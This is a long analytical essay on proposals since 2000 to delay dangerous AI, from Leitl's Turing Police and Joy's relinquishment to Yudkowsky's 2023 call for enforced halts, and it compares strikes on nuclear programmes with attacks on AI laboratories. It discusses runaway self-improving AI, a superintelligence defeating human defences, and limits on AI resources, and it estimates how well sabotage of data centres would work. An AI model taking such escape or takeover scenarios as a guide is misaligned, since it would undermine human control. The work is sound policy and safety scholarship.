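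This is a better argument than CYMM's, because a ban can be worth having even if a few people break it, provided it slows them down enough. Leitl's aim of reducing the number of dangerous projects rests on the same idea. But Finney's forecast depends on slow progress, which would give the public its warning and the police years to look for hackers, though it would also make the runaway that Leitl feared less likely. If AI improves suddenly, a hidden group has to succeed only once, perhaps before anyone has set up the police. Leitl expected people to "perk up" as soon as the field produced results. He was less sure about the hackers, and asked how much hardware the average one would own by 2020. He also believed that the internet already had enough computing power for a self-improving worm.

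Rogers considered regulation fruitless and disagreed with it on principle, but he worried more about governments than hobbyists. He too thought AI would improve fairly slowly, and that each government would therefore have a reason to expand its own AI at "the most voracious pace" it could still hope to control, to gain on the others. He added that scientists have a very poor record of keeping a technology to the uses they intended when people with money and power have other intentions.

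If Rogers was right, the governments meant to employ the Turing Police would be competing to build what the police were meant to prevent. A government could still arrest hobbyists in its own country, but it would need sabotage or bombs to stop a rival government. States have used both against nuclear programmes.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Den Otter was right that nuclear weapons have spread less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. But governments achieved this mainly with treaties, inspections, export controls and promises to defend their allies. Attacks on nuclear facilities have been rare, especially in peacetime. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks that took place between 1942 and 2007, and only two, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria,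 happened in peacetime.

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. Iraq never replaced it, but Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which used new Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, and the new programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Before the raid, the nuclear effort had been drifting, and the political push for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of her work in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*.

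Israel was right that Iraq was interested in a bomb. In a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq meant Osirak to provide know-how for a later reactor that would be outside international monitoring and better at making plutonium. So the raid may have closed off a path to a bomb. But Osirak itself was under inspection and poorly suited to making plutonium, and if Iraq had cheated, its foreign supplier would probably have stopped sending fuel.

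A simple calculation shows how the same raid can either delay a bomb or bring it closer. Suppose a programme needs W years of work at its present pace, and has done t years of it when a raid destroys a fraction q of what it has done. The government then multiplies its effort by k. The work remaining is W − (1 − q)·t, which now takes 1/k as long, so the delay is

t + [W − (1 − q)·t]/k − W

Let W be 10 years and t be 4 years. If the raid destroys everything (q = 1) and the government carries on at the same pace (k = 1), the delay is four years. If the government instead doubles its effort (k = 2), the bomb arrives a year earlier than it would have without the raid. If the raid destroys only a quarter of the work (q = 1/4), the delay at the old pace is one year, and the government can cancel it by increasing its effort by a sixth. At Osirak q was high, but k was also very high because the programme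 had been doing so little before the raid.

An attacker can estimate q from photographs of the damage but has to guess k, which depends on how frightened and angry the other government will be.

Iraq also hid the new programme well. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but United Nations inspectors later found about twenty. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) gives this ignorance as one reason the bombing achieved so little. The inspectors, who could enter buildings and demand documents, did much more than the bombing to dismantle the programme.

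Across their 16 cases, Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme, and that wartime raids delayed it less because attackers missed or did not know where to aim. They also found that raids worked best when the attacker struck long before any threat was imminent, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests this is because a country that has barely started may find it too expensive to begin again, especially if foreign suppliers are scared off. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a bomb. Syria seems to fit the first case, since there is no public sign that it tried to rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, although civil war broke out four years later. In her brief, Braut-Hegghammer also warns that an attack can push a programme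 underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. She prefers negotiation and cites the agreement that restrained North Korea from 1994. That example only partly supports her, because the agreement later collapsed and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

### Natanz and Fordow

In 2009 and early 2010 a computer worm later named Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the operation had set Iran back eighteen months to two years. Other experts doubted this, and international inspectors' figures support their doubts, since they show that Iran produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

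In September 2009, before anyone had identified the worm, Iran admitted that it had been secretly building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It told inspectors that it had done so because of threats of military attack. If that was the true reason, threats alone were enough to drive part of the programme underground. The worm also escaped from Natanz and infected around 100,000 computers, so programmers anywhere could study its code and reuse parts of it.

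Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman soon afterwards said one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. In November 2025 Iran's foreign minister said the damage was preventing Iran from enriching any uranium.

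The attacks more clearly reduced what outsiders knew about Iran's nuclear programme. Just before the war, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and its inspectors left the country. Some returned in August, but in November the agency reported that it still could not verify the stockpile. Satellite photographs showed work continuing at a deep underground site near Natanz, whose purpose was unclear. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, so they did not think the first attacks, eight months earlier, had delayed the programme enough.

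Fuhrmann and Kreps foresaw much of this in 2012. They noted that Iran had spread out its facilities, probably had some that nobody knew about, and had enough trained people to rebuild without much foreign help. They also thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, because states rarely bomb the nuclear sites of countries they have not already fought. Israel and Iran exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, a year before the larger attack.

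### How an AI laboratory differs

In 2000 AI looked like one of Bradbury's basement technologies, since anyone with a computer could try to write an AI program. The most capable systems are now more like his uranium plants. Companies train them on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and the buildings and their power lines are visible in satellite images. An attacker could find such a building more easily than an enrichment hall inside a mountain, and the owner would need months to replace it. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, so many people would rather control the chips than bomb the buildings.

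The comparison with a uranium plant is much weaker once a company has trained a model. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Iran could move its uranium but not copy it, whereas a company can keep copies of its model in five countries at once. Running one copy also takes far fewer chips than training did. Bombing the place where the company trained the model would therefore leave the model intact.

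A raid during training would achieve more, but less than destroying a centrifuge hall. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so they would lose the work since the last save and the time needed to find other chips. Many other chips exist, since data centres that run models for customers can often train them too, though less efficiently. Iran had no comparable civilian supply of centrifuges. In the formula, q would be small for the model and much larger for the hardware. A company with one big site would be set back far more than one with ten.

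The knowledge would survive even better. Israel said it had killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran had trained many others, even though its programme was fairly closed. AI researchers publish much of their work and move between companies, and thousands of them understand the main methods, so killing the staff of one laboratory would hardly slow its competitors.

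An attacked AI project would also be easier to hide from the public than Iran's uranium. No body like the International Atomic Energy Agency counts chips or checks training runs worldwide. Outsiders know about the leading projects largely because companies announce them and employees talk. After a bombing, companies would have strong reason to say less, and a government that had left AI to private firms might take over their research and classify it, which would also raise k. The next strike would then be less likely to hit the right target, and the hidden project would lose the "public supervision and error correction" that Yudkowsky wanted to protect in 1999. These changes affect the two terms that matter most in the inequality for judging a strike, the chance that it works and the danger that it adds.

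One result of the Osirak raid does support the case for force. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme again, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count the loss of such suppliers as one of the indirect benefits of bombing. AI companies depend on their chip suppliers even more than Iraq depended on France, so an attack that frightened those suppliers into cutting off a project could delay it for years. But a supplier, or the government that controls its exports, can refuse to sell without a bombing, and an attack might just as easily persuade the target's government to build its own chip factories.

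Force would have least effect on a model that its developer had already published. Some companies release weights for anyone to download, and one terabyte takes about a day over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Finney expected few secret hackers because they would have to spend years building the AI themselves for an uncertain reward. People who can download a model can skip that work, although they may have to rent chips to run the largest ones. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, CYMM's 20,000 people in dormitories and living rooms could already have copies, and destroying the laboratory that made it would not remove those copies.

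## What else was proposed, and what was a delay meant to achieve?

Even a ban that everyone obeyed, or the bombing of every dangerous laboratory, would probably only have delayed superhuman AI. On 3 October 2000, Yudkowsky asked Leitl what he would consider a win, because he wanted to know what the delay was for. Yudkowsky thought Leitl wanted to outlaw uploading along with AI and nanotechnology.

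He had misread Leitl about uploading. Five days earlier Leitl had told Molloy that "speeding up some things while inhibiting another" might save humanity, meaning speeding up uploading and inhibiting evolved AI. Leitl wasn't hostile to AI as such. Two and a half hours before Yudkowsky's question, he had written that people should push evolutionary methods much further as long as this didn't kill everyone, because he was tired of "chipping flint while sitting in front of the cave".

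Bostrom recommended the same general approach in *Existential Risks* and called it differential technological development. The goal is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, so the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the dates.

### Uploads first

Replying to a question from Molloy, Leitl explained on 29 September what he meant by a "mature" upload. An immature upload is a detailed simulation of one person's neurons, made from a brain scan. It is potentially immortal and controls its own surroundings, but is otherwise very human. A mature upload has edited itself heavily, or descends from copies that did. It needs far less hardware and thinks between a thousand and a million times faster than a living person. At the lower speed a year of thought takes about nine hours, and at the higher speed about half a minute.

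Leitl's second definition of mature uploads was a population that evolved AIs could not wipe out. This makes the plan partly circular, because waiting for mature uploads then means waiting until somebody can survive evolved AI. Leitl did not know how the uploads would manage this ("nice trick, that"), and he thought it unlikely that he or anyone else on the list would be among them. Ordinary people would depend on the uploads' "freely flowing milk of posthuman kindness" to protect them from AIs and to refrain from killing them.

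He trusted uploads more than AIs because they would start slowly, since a simulated brain is a clumsy program, and because they would start out human. He told Samantha Atkins that compassion would probably survive at least the first few steps of self-enhancement. That is a reason to trust an immature upload, but a much weaker reason to trust a mature one that has rewritten itself over thousands of subjective years.

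Finney, who doubted that a mass exodus into computers would make anyone safer, asked why it would be good for everyone to start together. Perhaps Leitl thought the race would be fairer if many people had a chance of winning, even if the winner then killed the losers, or that starting together would be safer for those who fell behind. These are different purposes for a delay, and only the second would prevent a catastrophe.

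The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick got a clearer answer when he asked Leitl what it meant to be "ready". Leitl replied on 1 May 2001 that it meant being less vulnerable. As uploads improved, he argued, they would converge on the same efficient designs as the AIs, so humanity would escape the threat by becoming "indistinguishable from the threat". But he acknowledged that the first people to upload might get impatient and refuse to wait for everyone else, "in which case we're dead meat, too".

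Leitl did say what winning was, but it is much harder to see how humanity would have got there. He thought uploading was harder than AI, so the restrictions would have had to last until uploading caught up. In 2000 he hoped for realistic computer models of nematode worms in ten to fifteen years, if somebody set up and funded a large project immediately. Researchers would then work up through fruit flies and mice to humans. A nematode has 302 neurons and a human has about 86 billion. Nobody funded the project on that scale, and OpenWorm, a volunteer effort that began in 2011, had not produced a complete model of the worm ten years later.

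By Leitl's own explanation of why AI was dangerous, a longer wait would also make breaking the ban more dangerous. He told Broderick that hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote for it, so a growing share of the world's computing power was going to waste, and an AI bred to use all of it would leap ahead. A ban on AI would not stop hardware improving, and Leitl needed better hardware for uploads. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, someone who breaks the ban after fifteen years has about a thousand times as much to work with as at the start, and after thirty years about a million times as much.

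In March 2000 Yudkowsky had put another difficulty to den Otter, who also preferred uploading. Yudkowsky thought nobody could upload a person perfectly at the first attempt. He thought the only direct route from nanotechnology to uploading was to adapt medical nanomachines to connect brains to computers, then let the slightly enhanced people work out the rest. On this view, the world would have to survive nanotechnology before it could have uploads.

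A world of uploads might not be pleasant either. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) asked what would happen if uploading arrived before human-level AI. Because uploads could copy themselves quickly and cheaply, Hanson expected wages to fall and evolution to favour minds that valued life even when it was hard or short. He thought total wealth would rise, and that people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to try to delay them. Leitl needed early uploads to hold back from copying and improving themselves until everyone else had caught up, but Hanson's uploads would compete fiercely from the start, which would put any that held back at a disadvantage.

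In one message Leitl said that people who refused to be uploaded would be left behind, powerless. In his reply to Molloy he said he would upload communities like the Amish by force, erase their memory of it, and let them continue their lives in a simulation without noticing. By 2001 he was considering telling them afterwards and giving them a day or two to decide whether to be terminated. He called forced uploading ethically "iffy". His proposals show that coercion first aimed at a few reckless laboratories could have spread to peaceful farmers.

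Leitl also wanted to use the delay to settle people beyond the Earth. This required cheap launches, portable self-sustaining ecosystems, and large machines that could copy themselves. He complained on 1 October that humanity gave the project very little priority. Brian Atkins thought it completely unlikely within twenty years, and he was right, since by then only a handful of people were living in orbit, on supplies from the ground.

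### Gradual change, limited machines, or a benevolent one

Samantha Atkins was most interested in the years before any superintelligence, because she thought people had to get those years right to avoid doing "something really stupid" in a panic. She wanted a picture of the future that both ordinary people and enthusiasts would support. She thought the public would be "marching in the streets with torches" if they were told about a wondrous machine mind and nothing about how they would look after themselves and their children.

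Leitl said people don't accept delayed gratification, so any such plan had to bring benefits in small steps. Atkins thought the right ideas could keep people committed for generations, and cited the Soviet Union, though she admitted it was not a healthy example. But she agreed that short-term benefits could often be made to serve long-term goals. In a reply to Rogers the same day, she suggested bringing AI into work and daily life a little at a time. To do this peacefully, society would have to make sure people's needs were met and they had some sane way to occupy themselves as machines took over more of their tasks.

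Leitl said he was "all for" her hope that people would merge with their machines. They disagreed mainly about whether there would be time. Her proposal works well if AI improves slowly enough for people to adjust and for researchers to notice what their colleagues are doing. If a laboratory can go from harmless to unstoppable in a week, goodwill built up over the years may not help at all.

Rogers proposed a more technical measure, limiting an AI's resources until its developers could deal with a failure. He thought an AI's growth could be controlled, because an AI "has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else". He expected even a limited AI to be extremely useful, and to earn or attract enough money to start moving people off the planet. He wanted to watch from a very safe distance when anyone removed the limits.

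This plan is attractive for one careful developer. But the income that pays for the spaceships is also a reason to loosen the limits, since a less limited AI would presumably earn more. A competitor who set no limits would earn more still, and because Rogers opposed regulation, nobody in his plan could make that competitor set any.

Yudkowsky did not want a delay. Before letting the AI grow, he would watch how its goals behaved and run the tests he had described to Leitl. Yudkowsky would go ahead once the AI was clearly more altruistic than its programmers and "smarter about what constitutes altruism". He imagined that the AI would then protect everyone as a "Sysop", named after the system operators who ran computer networks. It would give each person control over a share of the world's resources and prevent anyone from using those resources to harm others.

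Leitl also wanted an authority that would stop people from doing dangerous things. His was a human police force that would disband when the danger had passed, while the Sysop would be an AI that nobody could overrule.

Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, had attacked this idea two weeks earlier and demanded proof: "Don't tell me about nebulous goals & Co, prove it." He asked how Yudkowsky could guarantee that a mind would keep to its constraints while it grew by many orders of magnitude, when nobody knew what it would become. He asked how one program could predict what another would do in all circumstances, given the limits on formal proof that the logician Kurt Gödel had discovered. He also asked how programmers would get past the "complexity barrier" without using evolution, and how much computing the Sysop would need to predict the effects of its own decisions.

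The argument from Gödel is weaker than it sounds. No general method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, but programmers can write a particular program so that they can prove things about it. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met a precise specification. No one has such a specification for kindness, so Leitl's demand for a guarantee was reasonable. Yudkowsky couldn't meet it, but neither could Leitl for his uploads.

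### Joy's relinquishment and its critics

The best-known proposal outside the list came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired published in April 2000. Joy had long known that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would give people the power to remake the world, but he was surprised to find a realistic scenario for intelligent robots in part of a forthcoming book that the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him.

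Joy argued that these technologies differ from nuclear weapons in two ways. They can copy themselves, so one accident or attack can spread without limit, and they need no rare materials or large factories, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He considered moving into space, but doubted that people could do it in time and thought the danger might follow them. He thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the weapons. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative.

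Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies had precedents. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, and treaties later banned both biological and chemical weapons. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a strong ethical code, like the Hippocratic oath, and to report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that verification would be hard because companies were much more interested in the technologies he wanted to give up than they had ever been in chemical weapons.

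Max More, a philosopher who had co-founded the Extropy Institute, replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that relinquishment would fail because some countries and groups would carry on, and that a serious attempt to stop them would need an authority with frightening powers. He also thought relinquishment was wrong, because the same research might cure diseases and slow ageing, and people would die as a result of the delay. This second argument is strong against a permanent ban and weaker against a short one. If the research carries a real chance of killing everybody, people who value its cures also have to weigh that chance.

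Kurzweil answered Joy in his essay *Promise and Peril*. He thought nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole because thousands of firms were making things smaller, each for harmless reasons, and stopping them all would take a totalitarian government. The work would also continue underground, where the least responsible people would become the experts. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up only specific dangerous abilities. His example was the Foresight Institute's guidelines, under which nobody should build artificial replicators that could copy themselves in the natural environment. The guidelines also discouraged evolution in self-copying manufacturing systems, which was close to Leitl's rule for AI.

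Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that society can cope with things that copy themselves. They had appeared within a few decades, and defenders had kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computers. But the defenders succeeded because they could study each virus after it struck and repair the weakness before the next one, whereas Leitl expected only one strike. Kurzweil conceded in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that no purely technical defence would work against a hostile superintelligence, because it would find a way around anything designed by people, who would be less intelligent than it.

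Leitl agreed with Joy about the danger and with Kurzweil about giving up only narrow branches of research. He wanted the restriction to be temporary, whereas Joy named no point at which research could resume.

### Why Yudkowsky graded regulation below selective support

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's book-length account of how to build one. Section 6.2 gives a minus sign to regulation and relinquishment as policies, and a plus sign to "selective support". Selective support means helping projects that take Friendliness seriously in preference to those that don't.

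The grades depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to arrive before unfriendly AI, before nanotechnology, and while computers were still fairly weak. The last condition mattered because plentiful computing power makes it easier to produce an AI by brute force, without understanding it. A policy that slows all AI research does badly on the last two conditions.

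Suppose a careful team needs F years to build a Friendly AI, and a careless one needs U years to build an unfriendly one. Let m be how much faster the careful team works if people support it, and D the delay that a law imposes on everybody. The careful team finishes first if

F/m + D < U + D

The delay (D) is added to both teams' times, so it does not change who wins. If the careful team needs 20 years (F) and the other needs 10 (U), a five-year ban still leaves the careful team ten years behind. Doubling the careful team's speed (m = 2) would bring it level. If nanotechnology has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying the world, waiting twenty more years also adds a risk of about 18 per cent.

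This also explains much of the quarrel with Leitl. Yudkowsky expected to learn how to make AI safe by building AI, so a ban would stop his preparations. Leitl's preparations were uploading and spaceflight, which could continue during a ban on AI. His plan requires uploads to arrive in fewer than U + D years, so a longer D helps. More generally, people have a reason to want a delay if their safety work doesn't depend on building the dangerous technology.

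Yudkowsky also thought that slowing only the careless teams would help, but that a law could not easily do this. He expected any rules Congress adopted to be completely unworkable. In his view, relinquishment would also put the wrong teams ahead, because the people who worried about AI would give it up voluntarily and leave the field to the others. He took comfort from his belief that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well.

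That last argument is poor, because someone can be very good at making a program more capable and have no interest in its goals. Selective support also had practical weaknesses. It slowed nobody down, and it worked only if donors could recognise a careful project. In 2001 the person explaining how to recognise one was also running the project that most obviously qualified.

### Hibbard's case for politics

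Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed with Yudkowsky that intelligent machines could be very dangerous. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he called leaving politics out of the solution a fundamental error.

Hibbard argued that the owners of the most powerful AIs would choose the AIs' goals, whatever the programmers preferred. These AIs would run on computers costing billions, which only companies and governments could afford. Individual researchers might have the important ideas, and many would mean well, but rich organisations would hire them or buy or copy their ideas. A company would want profit, and a government would want political and military power. People who already had wealth and power would see that superhuman AI threatened their position, and would try to use it to protect themselves. Hibbard thought that only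 a broad public movement could force them to build AIs that served everyone. He wanted laws, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the laws.

His prediction about ownership proved accurate, since large companies with enormous computers now train the most capable models. This also weakens the case for selective support, because a donor can speed up a small careful team but can't make it faster than a company that spends thousands of times as much. He needed to assume only that employers could overrule their researchers, not that the researchers were foolish or wicked.

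But a law has to define safe AI, and Hibbard's own definition was not reassuring. In 2001 he had suggested training a program to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and building the result into intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky later replied that a superintelligence with that goal might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. If Congress had written Hibbard's rule into law in 2003, every company, however careful, would have had to follow it. This supports Yudkowsky's fear of premature technical rules, but it is not an argument against Hibbard's agency, which could have begun by finding out who was building what.

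### Who said what the time was for

A decade later, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy classified proposals like these in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can handle roughly the whole range of tasks people can. The survey separates social responses from external limits on an AI, such as confinement, and from choices about the AI's own design and goals. The social responses it lists are doing nothing, integrating AI into society, regulating research (including differential technological progress and international mass surveillance), enhancing human abilities (including uploading), and relinquishing the technology. The headings do not include attacks on laboratories.

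The plans of 2000 to 2003 fit this scheme as follows.

| Plan | Where it fits | Use of the time | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leitl | Regulation, human enhancement | Uploading, settling space | All who are willing have uploaded |
| Joy | Relinquishment | None given | Nothing |
| Samantha Atkins | Integration, human enhancement | Building trust and adapting people | No fixed point |
| Rogers | Limits from outside | Planning for failure, settling space | People are far enough away |
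| Hibbard | Regulation | Laws on what AIs value | No fixed point |
| Yudkowsky | The AI's own design | No delay wanted | The AI passes its tests |

Of those who proposed a delay, only Leitl and Rogers said when it should end. Leitl, who was willing to use the most violent means, was far more specific than Rogers about what he was waiting for. Having a goal made his plan easier to criticise, as Finney showed, but it also gave the authorities a reason to give up their powers eventually.

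## Why did Yudkowsky, who opposed coercion in 2000, later ask for it?

Yudkowsky was the only person in the debate of 2000 who wanted no delay. In March 2023 he asked governments to halt the training of powerful AI worldwide and indefinitely, and to be willing to destroy a data centre by air strike if a country defied them.

Yudkowsky's position in 2000 depended on his hope of building Friendly AI first. He told Leitl that coercion "only makes the situation worse", and that all he could do about the danger was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be the first to build it. He therefore assumed that a careful team could learn to make an AI benevolent in the time available. He also assumed that the other people likely to build an AI meant well, and that somebody would build one whatever the law said.

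### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008) defended building over banning in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He classified strategies by how much cooperation they need. A local strategy needs enough talent, money and determination in one place. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the nations of the world, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses, and he thought such strategies unworkable.

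Yudkowsky thought a single group could speed up a good technology, but slowing down a bad one was difficult because it needed the cooperation of a majority. Stopping a technology altogether was usually impossible because it required unanimity. He granted that political movements sometimes win, but said that they take decades and that history books mostly leave out the ones that failed. Raising a hundred million dollars was hard, he wrote, but "vastly easier" than pushing through a global political change.

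The right strategy also depended on how much damage one AI could do. If no single AI could cause a global catastrophe, and friendly AIs outnumbered the others, ordinary law might be enough. Legislators could make researchers publish their plans for keeping AIs friendly, and punish those whose AIs caused harm. A few people would still break the rules, but everyone else would be able to cope with the damage.

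Yudkowsky still expected the first self-improving AI to determine the outcome for everyone. If it was friendly, it could stop anyone from building a hostile rival, so the task was local, and somebody had to get Friendly AI right only once. But they had to succeed on the first attempt, before anyone with lower standards built a self-improving AI.

He also described a case in which humanity was doomed. In it, a single AI could destroy everyone despite the efforts of friendly AIs, and no AI was powerful enough to stop researchers from building more. People would keep building AIs until one of them did destroy everyone. Only unanimous restraint could prevent this, and he was glad the case seemed unlikely.

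In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky thought techniques such as neural networks were unsuitable for an AI that had to keep its goals intact while it rewrote itself. Researchers had improved neural networks for decades, but users still couldn't see how a network reached its decisions. In his worst case, the mature, publicly available techniques would be good enough to produce an unfriendly AI but useless for building a friendly one, unless researchers redid thirty years of work. The systems that alarmed him in 2023 were neural networks, so by his 2008 standards the field had taken roughly the path he most feared.

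### Why a good calculation should not persuade a killer

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (October 2008) gave a general reason for refusing to kill people for a good cause. He began with revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they overthrow, then become corrupt themselves. He argued that evolution may have made people prone to believe that taking power would be good for the tribe, because ancestors who believed this and took power had more descendants. If so, a person's strong feeling that seizing power would help everyone is poor evidence that it would. He called this running on "corrupted hardware".

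To override the feeling, he proposed a rule that people should not murder for the good of the tribe, even when murder would benefit the tribe. He preferred that wording to "even when it seems to benefit the tribe" because somebody always answers that in his case the benefit is real.

Yudkowsky then considered the philosopher's example of a train that will kill five people unless somebody pushes one person in front of it. A person could answer that humans, with their corrupted hardware, can never be as certain as the example stipulates. Yudkowsky thought this answer avoided the question, since life does sometimes force such choices on people. He still kept the rule for himself, but he wouldn't have required it of a well-designed AI that lacked the human bias. He based the rule on its consequences, since he thought people do less harm if they refuse to calculate in these cases.

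This is a better reply to Leitl than anything Yudkowsky had said on the list. The earlier inequality for judging a strike assumes that a would-be bomber's estimates are honest guesses, which may be too high or too low, but corrupted hardware would push them all in one direction. In the earlier example, 200 people can each act alone, and each wrongly approves of a strike 1 per cent of the time. If a flattering bias raises everybody's estimate by half a standard deviation, each person's chance of wrongly approving rises to about 3.4 per cent, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack rises from 87 per cent to more than 99 per cent. Consulting like-minded friends would not help much, because they would share the bias.

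### The essay of March 2023

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's response to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that if anybody built a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like current conditions, everyone would die.

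Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power allowed for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to prevent large training runs.

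Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, so Yudkowsky added notes over the next two days. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre with ordinary weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He wanted the allies to say so clearly and well in advance, because he thought vagueness about such commitments had started both world wars. He agreed with critics that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that threatening a country that had not signed would be extraordinary.

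Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter explains why he later asked for force. He still thought unanimous strategies were impossible, writing in the notes that a plan would not be viable if every country had to join voluntarily. But a coalition prepared to use force doesn't need the last few countries to agree. The air strike therefore turns a unanimous strategy into a majoritarian one, which he had always considered possible, though hard.

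Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do what he asked. Not long before, he had advised people who hoped for a ban on AI to first get a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous), which he thought was far easier to ban. In the notes, he called his proposal "this ultimate last resort" and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to give people other options.

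### Which of his beliefs changed

His estimate of how long safety would take changed the most. In 2000 he had hoped for a working seed AI by 2010, with tests of its friendliness before launch. In TIME he observed that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current state, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Earlier he had argued that a ban was useless because it delayed careful and careless teams equally. But if the careful team now needs 30 years and the careless one 5, supporters would have to make the careful team more than six times faster for it to win, which is implausible. If safety research can continue during a ban, a ban of more than 25 years would also let the careful team finish first.

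He also stopped relying on the builders, though he did not accuse them of wanting to harm anyone. Many researchers, he wrote, expected a catastrophe and said so in private, but believed that others would carry on even if they themselves resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, and Yudkowsky thought that hearing this should make any sensible person panic. In 2000 he had trusted engineers' intentions more than their competence. By 2023 he thought their intentions made almost no difference, because competition left nobody free to act on them.

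Yudkowsky's later call for coercion brought him closer to Hibbard's view that the solution had to be political. But Hibbard worried about who would choose an AI's goals, while Yudkowsky thought nobody who built one could control it.

That belief also removed the reason to be first. In 2000 he expected one group to launch the decisive AI and thought it better for that group to be a careful one. In 2023 he described superhuman AI as a technology that "can have no true owner" and would kill Americans and Chinese alike. On this view a country gains nothing by winning the race, so its rivals also have a selfish reason to stop, if they believe him. He also no longer treated the launch as inevitable, although he thought it very likely.

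Yudkowsky stopped citing nanotechnology as a reason to hurry. In 2008 he still wanted Friendly AI to arrive before it, but his 2023 essay mentions molecular manufacturing only as something a hostile AI might use. In terms of the inequality, delay no longer had its main side effect (r), but air strikes added another, the risk of nuclear war.

### What a halt is meant to buy

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, developed the essay's demands into a more detailed policy. Governments would move large collections of advanced chips to places where inspectors from several countries could monitor them. Because nobody knows how much computing power is fatal, they suggested a very low limit of about eight of the best chips of 2024. Anyone with more would need supervision. Governments would also ban the publication of research that makes AI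 training more efficient. If a country began building a forbidden data centre, the others would first ask it to stop, then warn it, and finally destroy the building by sabotage or a conventional strike.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggested using the time gained by the halt to enhance human intelligence with biotechnology, so that the enhanced people could solve the problem that no one else had been able to solve.

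In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued against waiting for human enhancement. He compared AI to building an airliner and enhancement to enlarging a living bird until it could do the same job. If the airliner was easier, he wrote, "the wait could be fatal", because somebody would build an unfriendly AI while the careful people were still working on enhancement. An enforced ban on building the AI removes this objection, but the ban has to last long enough. If enhancement works only on embryos, the first researchers it produces will need about twenty-five years to grow up and train.

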